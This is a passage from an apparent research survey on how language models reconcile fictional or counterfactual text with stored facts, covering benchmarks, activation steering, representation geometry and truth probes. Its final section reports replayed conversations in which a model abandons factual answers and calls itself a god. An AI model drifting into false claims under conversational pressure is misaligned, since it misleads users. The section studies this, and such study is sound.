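The last column comes from a separate test of 100 questions. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's false answer every time. A question about fiction usually belongs to this third regime, because "in the story" and "in reality" indicate which source to use. If so, the clarity of the question should affect the answer more than the tower's fame does.

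The effect of fame is harder to interpret. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence didn't contradict anything the model knew. Models are also more likely to know facts about famous subjects, and the main analysis didn't separate knowing a fact well from knowing it at all. The evidence for the first regime is weaker still, because Jeripity Venkata inferred the role of coherence from earlier studies and didn't vary it.

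How often models accept a false statement also depends on the language of the prompt. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models in 13 languages, with 1,404 false statements in each. One example states that George Washington lives in India and tells the model to answer from that statement. Models followed such statements less often in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, where they also recalled real facts relatively well. In English, Llama-3-70B responded with an apology and an explanation that Washington had lived in the United States.

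Aggarwal and colleagues see this as a trade-off between recalling facts and following the text, which seems plausible. But a model that follows the text more closely in Nepali doesn't necessarily separate fiction from fact better in that language, because it may not know the real fact in Nepali. Anyone testing the tower story in several languages should first check that the model knows the tower's real location in each language.

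### Can the model still recover Paris?

The simplest test is to tell the model to use its own knowledge while the false sentence is still in the prompt. This instruction cut Claude's false answers from 100% to 8%. That is evidence against the idea that the false sentence overwrites the fact in the model's activations, at least for a single sentence and for facts the model knew. DeepSeek V3 still gave the false answer 71% of the time, which is harder to interpret. It may have been unable to retrieve the fact, or it may have followed the instruction badly.

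It is harder to tell whether Paris is present in the activations while the model is answering "Rome". Researchers usually test this with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which words score highest there. Ortu and colleagues found that the scores of both the true and the false word at the last token rose from layer to layer, reaching about 15 by the end. Fouilhé and colleagues measured the gap between the two answers in each layer and found that it became clear only in the second half of the network, in every family of models they tested.

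Of the studies covered here, these two try most directly to decode the displaced fact, but neither is conclusive. Both tracked only the scores of the true and false words. The score for "Apple" might rise just because the model expects the name of some technology company, in which case the score for "Samsung" would rise too. The logit lens can also miss information, particularly in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost no sign of either answer in the first 15 layers, while the last layer alone supplied about half of the final scores.

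Changing the activations provides stronger evidence. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a switch that controls whether a model answers from the text or from memory. They gave a model a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, then asked where Paris is and told the model either to use the statement or to ignore it. After training on this task, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 answered correctly under both instructions on 85% to 95% of items.

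The researchers then compared runs that differed only in the instruction and copied activations at the last token from one to the other. This led them to a single direction in a single layer that controls which source the model uses. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, an investigator can set the switch to a value $c$ with

$$h\leftarrow h+(c-u\cdot h)\,u,$$

which leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. One value makes the model answer from the text and another makes it answer from memory. The direction also worked in versions of the same models without the special training, and on prompts with no instruction about which source to use.

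The switch that Minder and colleagues found can bring out an answer that appears nowhere in the text, as the tower story requires, whereas the space index that Steele and colleagues found selected between two colours that the text had stated. The switch is a single number, so it can't contain "Paris" or "France", and the model must still be able to retrieve the fact from its weights while the false statement is in the prompt. Nobody in these studies tested whether the space index and the switch are related.

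These experiments used bare false sentences or, in the case of Li and colleagues, passages written to persuade, rather than stories. "The capital of Poland is London" is a mistaken claim about the real world, and a model that repeats it may be treating it as a correction. A story about a wizard makes no claim about the real world, so the real fact might be easier to recover. But a story also repeats its invented facts and surrounds them with supporting detail, both of which made models follow the text more.

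An investigator could test this directly with the tower story:

1. Check that the model places the tower in Paris when there is no story.
2. Add the story, then ask where the tower is in the story and where it is in reality.
3. At the last token of each question, compare the score for Paris with the score for Madrid in every layer.
4. Repeat this with an invented landmark in place of the tower. If Paris leads Madrid by more when the story is about the Eiffel Tower, the extra lead comes from what the model knows about the tower.
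5. Push the activations along the text-or-memory direction and see whether the answer to the story question changes from the story's city to "Paris".

If Paris has no lead during the story question, this may be because the question doesn't require the tower's real location. The lack of a lead would suggest overwriting only during the reality question. The procedure also tests only the altered fact, not its consequences, such as which language people speak around the tower.

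### The singing peanut

In *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) studied a similar competition in people by recording their brain activity as they listened to short stories in Dutch. They measured the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word is harder to fit into its context. In one story, a peanut sings and dances because he has met a girl. The story ends by saying either that the peanut was in love or that he was salted.

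Outside the story, "salted" is far more natural than "in love". But after listeners heard the story, their larger N400 was to "salted". The story had made the impossible sentence acceptable and the ordinary one harder to process. Nieuwland and Van Berkum concluded that context can immediately overrule basic knowledge about what is alive, without listeners first working out the ordinary meaning and rejecting it.

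In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) tested six language models and three sets of word vectors on the same stories. Word vectors represent words by which other words tend to appear near them, and cannot follow a plot. Some of these systems fully reproduced the human pattern. Michaelov and colleagues argue that patterns in how words occur together can be enough to produce the effect. It may therefore not require a mental model of the situation in the story, which psychologists had often used to explain such effects.

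The same problem could affect the tower story. If the story mentions the Colosseum, pasta and the Tiber, "Rome" will become more likely whether or not the model has understood that the tower is there. A control story could keep those details but replace the tower with a different landmark. If the model is then asked about the tower and is just as likely to answer "Rome", the surrounding words are probably responsible.

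The peanut experiments also leave open whether listeners still know the ordinary fact after hearing the story. A larger N400 to "salted" shows that they didn't expect the word at that point in the story, but they presumably still knew that people eat peanuts with salt. An investigator could test whether a model retains this fact by asking it, after the story, what shops usually sprinkle on peanuts.

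## Testing which real-world facts carry over into the story

If a story puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model still has to fill in the rest of the story's world. The text never mentions which country Rome is in or what language people speak there, but most readers know. A model that stored the story completely apart from its parametric knowledge couldn't answer either question. Even if it stores the story separately, the model has to use real-world facts inside the story, except where the story changes them.

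### Lewis on truth in fiction

In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), the philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of which real-world facts carry over into a story. One of his examples is that Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo Station. As far as Lewis knew, Arthur Conan Doyle's stories never mention this, but they put Holmes in Baker Street, which is nearer to Paddington in the real London.

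Lewis starts from the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. Some of these are very strange, since nothing in the stories rules out a London with its stations in other places. He therefore compares the worlds by how much they differ from ours. Suppose, as a simplification, that a number $d$ measures this difference. A statement $\varphi$ is then true in the story when

$$\text{for some } w\in S_{\varphi},\quad d(w)<d(w')\ \text{ for every } w'\in S_{\neg\varphi}.$$

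Both $S_{\varphi}$ and $S_{\neg\varphi}$ contain worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. The statement $\varphi$ is true in the worlds of $S_{\varphi}$ and false in those of $S_{\neg\varphi}$.

For the tower story, $\varphi$ might be "Rome is in Italy". The text fits a world where the tower is in Italy, but also one where Rome is in France. A world with one misplaced building differs less from ours than a world with a misplaced capital, so Rome is still in Italy in the story, and so are the tower's visitors.

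When people are wrong about the real world, it is less clear whether the facts or their beliefs carry over into the story. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Holmes concludes that a snake climbed a bell rope to reach its victim. Lewis cites an objection that this species can't climb ropes. If the real facts about snakes carry over, Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis therefore offered another version of his account, in which the common beliefs of the author's community carry over instead. He also thought facts could carry over from other fiction, so a dragon may breathe fire even if its own story never mentions fire. Researchers can avoid most of these disputes by asking about facts that are both true and widely known.

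### Three questions about one change

Lewis's account suggests asking three questions about the story, here before the wizard arrives:

1. **The altered fact:** In the story, which city is the tower in?
2. **A consequence:** In the story, which country are the tower's visitors in?
3. **An unchanged fact:** In the story, which country is Rome in?

The answers are more informative together than separately:

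| Tower's city | Visitors' country | Rome's country | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Italy | Italy | The model combined the story with real knowledge |
| Paris | France | Italy | It ignored the story |
| Rome | France | Italy | It gave the altered fact but missed the consequence |
| Rome | France | France | It changed a fact that the story left alone |
| Rome | "The story doesn't say" | "The story doesn't say" | It treated the story as sealed off |

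A question about a consequence of the tower's move should have different answers in the story and in reality. Asking which currency visitors use wouldn't work, because France and Italy both use the euro. The word "Italy" also shouldn't appear in the story, or the model could copy it. Once the wizard has moved the tower to Cairo, the visitors' country should be Egypt. A model that answers "Cairo" and "Italy" has updated the tower's location but not the country. To check whether the model has also relocated similar landmarks, an investigator could ask where the Louvre is.

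A model may answer wrongly about the visitors because it failed to represent the story's change, or because it represented the change but failed to reason with it. A correct answer about the tower's city doesn't show which failure occurred, since the model can copy "Rome" from the text. Benchmarks that use altered worlds differ in how well they separate these failures.

### Ignoring the change and overapplying it

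*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) studies questions that need one fact from the prompt and another from the model's weights, such as "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" The paper describes two failures. In *context-ignoring*, the model falls back on its stored knowledge. In *context-overfitting*, it applies the premise even where the premise is irrelevant.

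GPT-4o and GPT-5 first received a premise about cause and effect, followed by a yes-or-no question, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was also fine-tuned on 160 examples with written reasoning.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds a new one | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75%, or about 90% after fine-tuning |
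| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50%, and only slightly better after fine-tuning |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and almost perfect for GPT-5 |

The scores for premises that contradict reality look very low, but some of the questions have debatable answers. A reader who accepts that heavy rain makes deserts expand might still doubt that so much rain is good for cacti. A yes-or-no answer also can't show whether the model missed the premise or reasoned badly from it. The models in Jeripity Venkata's tests readily repeated a false sentence given on its own, so repeating an altered fact may be much easier for a model than combining it with other facts.

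To see what fine-tuning does, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts. The models learned to join two facts into a third:

$$(e_1,r_1,e_2)\ \text{and}\ (e_2,r_2,e_3)\ \Rightarrow\ (e_1,r_1,r_2,e_3)$$

Here each $e$ is an entity and each $r$ is a relation. In the tower story, $e_1$ is the tower, $e_2$ is Rome and $e_3$ is Italy. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions whose premise replaced the first link, replaced the second or was irrelevant.

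The models quickly learned to repeat the entity in the premise, which is the right answer whenever the premise replaces the second link. But they didn't learn when to use the premise, and they never did well with irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of the examples. When fine-tuned on a factual task in a new format, the models quickly reached 100%, so further training wasn't harmful in itself.

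Mixing the altered premises into the original training worked much better. Accuracy on the worst of the three types approached 100%, and the models reached that level faster when a special token marked the altered premises. This is encouraging for fiction, since novels often contain signs that they are fictional. However, the toy models handled only one changed link at a time, and Yamin and colleagues warn that such training can harm performance on factual tasks.

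The small models applied the premise too broadly, while the large ones mostly made mistakes when it contradicted real-world facts. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from developers' efforts to make commercial models factual, but they didn't test this. Fine-tuning did make Llama 3.1 8B worse at handling irrelevant premises, as it had with the small models.

### When the prompt states the rule

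*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reason from premises that contradict facts the models learned in training. Its benchmark, CounterLogic, has 1,800 arguments about nested categories, in nine logical forms. For example, a valid argument with a false conclusion might be that all felines are cats and all cats are Siamese, so all felines are Siamese. Half of the arguments are valid and half of the conclusions are true, so a model can't succeed by judging only whether the conclusion is true.

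They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on this benchmark and five other datasets, telling the models to reason only from the premises. Accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with real-world knowledge and 58% when it didn't. The comparison covers valid arguments, so the models often rejected valid reasoning when its conclusion was false in the real world. People do this too, and psychologists call it belief bias.

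Negation widened the gap, which exceeded 30 points for arguments of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". Adding more steps to an argument didn't widen it, so the models weren't simply losing track of the steps.

Joishy and colleagues then asked the models to flag the conflict first, by judging whether a statement was true in reality before they got the logic problem. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4. When they put both requests in a single prompt, the benefit disappeared.

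Recalling the real fact made the premise easier to follow, which is modest evidence that the two are stored separately. If they shared a single slot, recalling the real fact should have made the premise harder to follow. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse for some models, which were less likely to accept a document's false answer after giving their own. The instructions may explain the difference, because Joishy and colleagues had told the models to follow the premises. An investigator could ask a model where the Eiffel Tower really is before asking about the story, and see whether its answers about the story improve.

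Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, used a much simpler task. A model reads the commentary on a penalty shoot-out, in which each team takes five shots, and names the winner. The prompt states the rules, which may be absurd. The researchers tested 14 models on 100 games under each set of rules:

| Rules | Reasoning models (2) | Cheaper models (5) | More expensive models (7) |
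|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 98.8% | 93.7% |
| A miss scores a point | 100% | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| The lowest score wins | 100% | 99.2% | 91.0% |
| Teams shoot the net at the ball | 100% | 98.4% | 93.3% |
| Teams shoot the net at the ball and a miss scores | 100% | 96.4% | 83.1% |

Both reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Llama from Nvidia, were perfect. The weakest model, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81% with ordinary rules to 48% when misses scored. A model that ignored this change completely would name the wrong team in every game except a draw. If each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, the share of draws is

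$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}}{2^{10}}=\frac{252}{1024}\approx 25\%,$$

so such a model would score about 25%. Even Gemma must therefore have applied the absurd rule at least some of the time.

Albright and colleagues point out that the errors could be chance mistakes rather than effects of real football's rules. Comparing close games with lopsided ones could help distinguish the two. Miscounting should mostly cause errors in close games, whereas a model that reverts to the ordinary rule should fail just as often when one team wins 5–0.

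The models' average accuracy fell from 95% to 82% when they were shown three solved examples. But the researchers ran this test on games from the half that models found harder, so the examples may not have caused the drop.

### When the model has to find the rule

Stories seldom state their rules as plainly as Absurd World does. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) has models work out the rules from 10 to 12 descriptions of what happens in an invented world. A model first writes rules to explain the descriptions, then rewrites them in a precise form, uses them to make predictions and reviews its own work. Each stage runs in a fresh session that receives only the text of earlier answers. Two language models judged the results, and a person settled their disagreements when these were frequent.

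| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady push gives a steady speed ($F=mv$) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The totals are 6, 6 and 0 out of 15, but the criteria for passing were strict. A model had to get both sets of rules and every prediction right, without using banned words such as "gravity". In the first two worlds, it also had to organise its rules well. GPT-5.5 got all the physics right in all five of its trials in the $F=mv$ world, but failed three of them only because its list of rules was redundant or badly organised. Without the requirement to organise rules well, 9 of the 15 trials in the $F=mv$ world would have passed.

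The shrinking world, which Zhang calls Decay World, is the most revealing. A quantity $q$ there follows

$$q(t)=0.99^{t}\,q(0).$$

A spring that swings 10 cm at first therefore swings 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. In 60 numerical predictions, the models never got the direction of a change wrong, but they got the size wrong in 23. Their most common mistake was to assume that the energy shrank and calculate the other quantities from it. In real physics, a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so this reasoning would give $10\times\sqrt{0.99^{100}}\approx 6.0$ cm. The models followed the invented rule in words but went back to real physics in the calculation.

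The stages show where each trial went wrong. In three Decay World trials, two by Claude and one by GPT-5.5, the model stated the rules correctly at both stages but still got at least one prediction wrong, so it failed to reason with rules it had already written down. In the $F=mv$ world, Gemini failed to find the rules in four trials but made acceptable predictions in three of them, so correct predictions don't guarantee that a model can state the rule behind them. The models also often missed their own mistakes. In each world, they reported no earlier error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

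Five trials per model in each world are too few to rank the models reliably, but the design is worth copying. CounterLogic and Absurd World give models the rule, so they don't have to discover it, but a wrong answer still doesn't show whether the model registered the rule. Asking the model to restate the rule before using it would help. The model could copy its restatement from the prompt, though, so a stronger check would be to find the rule in the activations and patch it, as with the tower's location.

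### Longer chains of consequences

Changing one fact may affect many others. If nobody had ever adopted smartphones, what would have happened to mobile internet, or to how people arrange to meet? *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses 220 questions like this, some from forums about worldbuilding and alternate history. Because the questions have no single right answer, GPT-5.4 broke each response into causes and effects, then scored the links between them and how well the response met a list of requirements for that question. The scores correlated at 0.83 with human ratings.

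GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. Wang and colleagues then sorted the problems in responses that scored below 60. A response could have more than one problem.

| Model | Drifted from the premise | Left gaps between cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 61.9% |

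Drift is closer to losing the altered fact than to reasoning badly from it, and the reverse is true of gaps. Gaps were much more common in these responses, which fits Zhang's finding that models can state a rule and still fail to apply it. These three models are the newest in the tests covered here, but their developers have since replaced them, so newer models may well score higher.

### Replacing real names with invented ones

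Another way to make an altered world is to keep the structure of reality and change the names. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) has two matching sets of 6,290 documents, one with real names and one with invented names. In the invented set, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. General knowledge applies in both sets, so hospitals have doctors and a parent's parent is a grandparent. Lewis would expect the same knowledge to hold in a story set in Metrovale.

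Six models answered 1,200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The score, F1, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. Without any documents, the models scored about 20 when the questions used real names and close to 0 when they used invented ones. When the models were given ten documents that included the right ones, the gap vanished or reversed. The models could reason about the invented world as well as the real one when they were given its facts.

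The gap remained when the models had to search for the documents. A single search widened it slightly, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini, while alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 points. Gu and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to the search tool, which found the right documents less often when the names were invented. This comparison separates failures to find a fact from failures to reason with it. In a second task, the models had to follow links from one page to another, and real names helped them even when they could read the full text of each page.

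A later comparison found that invented names lowered scores slightly even without a search. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles, using rules to keep each text consistent. All nine models scored lower on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

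When the models got reasoning questions about the invented versions wrong, they gave the original real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. This is weak evidence that real facts rarely intrude on fiction, because every name had been replaced and little in the text would point to the original. The tower story mixes real names with an altered fact, so it is more like the versions in which Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details. Accuracy tended to be lowest when they replaced about half, and it partly recovered as they replaced more. A story set in a lightly altered Rome may therefore be harder for a model than one set in Metrovale. The researchers didn't report how often the models gave the real answer in the mixed versions, which would be the more useful figure here.

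### Training in invented worlds

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models to search for information in worlds that share no facts with ours. A program generated the people, their families and friendships, and an article about each person. The models learned by answering about 55,000 questions, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?", and were rewarded for correct final answers.

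The skill carried over to real topics. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 44.2 to 64.1. All four models also improved on both versions of SynthWorlds (these are F1 scores):

| Model | Real names, before and after | Invented names, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 → 34.6 | 9.9 → 34.2 | 7.8 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 → 39.1 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 8.0 → −1.5 |
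| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 → 26.7 | 10.3 → 18.3 | 7.0 → 8.4 |

Kabra and colleagues say that this training closes the gap between real and invented names, while training on real Wikipedia questions preserves or widens it. They argue that a model can answer some real questions from memory but has to search when the world is invented. The table supports the claim for the two Qwen models, but the gap barely shrank for Llama and grew slightly for Phi.

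The gains also don't show that the models got better at handling contradictions, because nothing in these worlds conflicts with a real fact. A program could add such conflicts by placing a few real landmarks in the wrong cities and asking about their surroundings. The questions would also have to cover landmarks left in their real cities, or the models might learn to overapply the change, as Yamin and colleagues' small models did.

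## Testing whether the context rewrites the model's learned representations

The tests so far have mostly concerned one fact at a time, such as which city the tower is in. A story can also change what a familiar word means throughout. If a novel takes place in a country where Friday comes straight after Monday, the name of every weekday means something slightly different from what the model learned. The activations at those words may come to reflect the new order, and they might no longer reflect the ordinary one.

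Researchers have used two measurements to test whether context changes a model's learned representations. They map how the model arranges concepts by checking which words have similar activations. They also use *truth probes*, trained to separate true statements from false ones, to see whether a text changes what the model represents as true.

### Words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid to give familiar words a new arrangement. They then generated a long, meaningless text by moving randomly from each word to one of its neighbours and writing down the words visited. Llama-3.1-8B received only this text, which never mentions a grid, but a model that has inferred the layout should predict that the next word will be a neighbour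 of the last one.

The researchers averaged the activations for each word over its recent appearances. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the words along the first two directions. The plot showed no grid when the text was short, but once the text was long enough, the words lay roughly in their positions on the hidden grid. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruit. By layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

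To measure this without relying on a picture, Park and colleagues calculated a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly, which the researchers took as a sign that the model learns the layout first and then uses it.

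The improvement was sudden. Accuracy rose slowly at first, then much faster, and larger grids needed longer texts to reach the turning point. Park and colleagues compared this with a model that simply copies, and so needs to have seen a word only once to know a neighbour. If the text picks among $n$ words at random, the chance that a given word has appeared within $l$ tokens is

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

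For a ring of 50 words, this comes to 64% after 50 tokens. Neither this curve nor the version that requires two sightings has a sudden turn, so neither matches Llama's results. But this rules out only a copier that works perfectly after one or two sightings, because a model that copies might need many more.

### When the days of the week change order

The grid words had no strong existing arrangement for the new one to displace. Weekdays are a better test of overwriting because models already represent them as a circle in calendar order. Park and colleagues placed the seven days around a ring in shuffled order, making neighbours of days that don't normally follow each other, and showed the model pairs of these neighbours.

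The ordinary circle of days remained in the first two principal components, the directions in which the days differed most, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model's predictions changed. At first they followed the calendar order, but this tendency soon weakened, and with more examples they followed the new ring.

The activations therefore contained both orders, and the predictions followed the one that fitted the text. This is close to what we would expect if the model stored the two orders separately. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also asked the model which day really follows Monday while the shuffled pairs were still in the prompt. The ordinary circle may have been present but unusable. Researchers could test this by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model then got the calendar wrong.

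Park and colleagues ran a causal test on their main layouts. They changed the first two components of a word's activation to match those of another word, as if moving it across the map. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. On the grid, the figures were 57% and 17%. Also changing a third component raised the success rate to 77% on the ring and 68% on the grid. The map evidently has some influence on the predictions, though the researchers call the causal relationship incomplete. They report no such test for the weekdays.

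### A by-product of copying

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, from ICLR Blogposts, gives a less dramatic explanation. An *induction circuit* is a well-known mechanism for repeating patterns with two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the word after it. Induction heads then find earlier appearances of the current word and predict whatever followed it. In a random walk, any word that has followed "apple" must be a neighbour of "apple", so repeating it is always correct.

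If models solve the task this way, switching off these heads should ruin their predictions. The post reports approximately these accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B on the four-by-four grid:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 others, chosen at random | 0.85 |
| The 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| The 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| The 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

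The grid still appeared in the activations without the induction heads, but it broke up without the previous-token heads. This suggests that the map is a side effect of mixing each word with the one before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. A small calculation supports the idea. Give each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$, then add the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

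Here $N(i)$ is the set of word $i$'s neighbours. A plot of the vectors is a shapeless cloud before this step and a clear grid afterwards. No language model is involved, so a grid in the activations doesn't prove that a model has understood a layout.

The same mixing could explain why the calendar survived. Adding some of Thursday's vector to Monday's would normally leave much of Monday's vector in place. This is an inference, because the post covers only the grid. If it is right, the weekday result shows that nothing was erased, but it doesn't show that the model formed a second idea of the week and kept it separate from the original.

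As the post acknowledges, the explanation also has a gap. Previous-token heads work from the start of a text, but the grid becomes clear only much later.

Two further studies offer evidence that copying isn't the full explanation. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed stretches of a grid walk with stretches of a ring walk over the same 16 words. When the text contained equal amounts of each, Llama-3.1-8B's activations represented both layouts in separate directions. They argue that copying would have blended the two sets of neighbours into one map. They also transferred the last token's activation from a grid text to a ring text that ended with the same word. In late layers, this switched the model's preference almost completely to the grid.

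That patch is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last token's activation late in the network is close to a finished prediction. The patch may have carried over a few likely next words rather than a layout. Kowalyshyn and colleagues list switching off individual heads as a next step, which would better separate the two explanations. They conclude that copying and a grasp of the overall structure work together, but the evidence for copying is currently stronger.

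Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 27B on walks through a grid of 36 words. Each test walk was five words long, and no four-word stretch of it had appeared earlier in the text. The model favoured the correct neighbours about as strongly as when the text had included the whole walk once. It therefore wasn't relying on long remembered passages, but the individual word pairs could still have appeared earlier, and an induction circuit can work from those pairs alone.

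### New meanings that models struggle to use

If a text has replaced a word's meaning, the model should be able to use the new meaning for other purposes. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using four open models (three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B). They arranged words on grids or along lines and first confirmed that the models' activations came to reflect the layouts.

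They then asked for the next word in two ways. In the first, the text formed the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model just had to continue it. In the second, the text was in the user's message, and the model had to start its reply with the next word. Only a few tokens of formatting and instruction separated the text from the answer in the second version, yet models that had predicted reliably in the first struggled. The layout was still just as clear in their activations. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it to respond.

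In a harder task, the model saw the walk and then several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it on the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid and lower on most other layouts. When the prompt instead stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. The activations at words in the examples also reflected the layout less clearly than the activations at the same words in the walk. The new arrangement therefore seems to have been partly tied to the walk, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting replacement of the model's learned representations.

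Models that reason in writing before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models tested were almost perfect, however, when the prompt described the grid. All four reasoning models date from 2025, and current models may well do better.

A novelist who moves the Eiffel Tower usually says so, which is more like stating the coordinates than leaving the model to infer them. Such a change should therefore be easier for models to use than a pattern the story only implies, such as a social ranking that readers have to work out from who bows to whom.

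### What a conversation does to "true" and "false"

A new arrangement of words doesn't show what the model treats as true. This was the subject of *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which found little change after the story about a civilisation inside the sun. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied either "Yes" or "No" as the answer, and recorded the activation at that word. A truth probe learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For a set of questions, they calculated

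$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the wrong one. A positive margin means that the right answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the wrong ones do.

Their first probe failed when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers. The margin turned negative even for basic science questions, apparently because the probe had learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so that it had to find a direction that worked for both. Anyone who probes a story needs a similar precaution, since a story also changes which answers are called for.

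With the new probe, they replayed two conversations in which a model makes unusual claims. In one it discusses its own consciousness. In the other it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation turned negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

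| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

In the story tests, the user asked for a story and the model's reply contained it. Besides the story about the sun, the researchers used one in which a language model with the tested model's name becomes conscious. It moved the margin somewhat more than the sun story did, but much less than the conversations did. It is the better comparison because it shares a topic with the consciousness conversation, so the difference between those two probably comes from how the text presents the claims. However, the researchers tested only two stories, and both were plainly fiction. Interactive fiction, in which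 the model speaks as a character for many turns, might have effects closer to those of the conversations.

Overwriting would produce a negative margin, because the new claim would have replaced the old one. However, the changes were easy to reverse. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakras conversation, one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin partway back. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play, in which the activations adapt to the current role while the model's knowledge stays the same.

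Their interpretation is plausible, but these reversals don't prove that the model recovered the real facts from its weights. In both cases the added text supported the factual side, so the model could have taken its position from that text. A stricter test would change the model's role without supplying the answer, perhaps by asking it to ignore the conversation and answer as if writing an encyclopedia entry.

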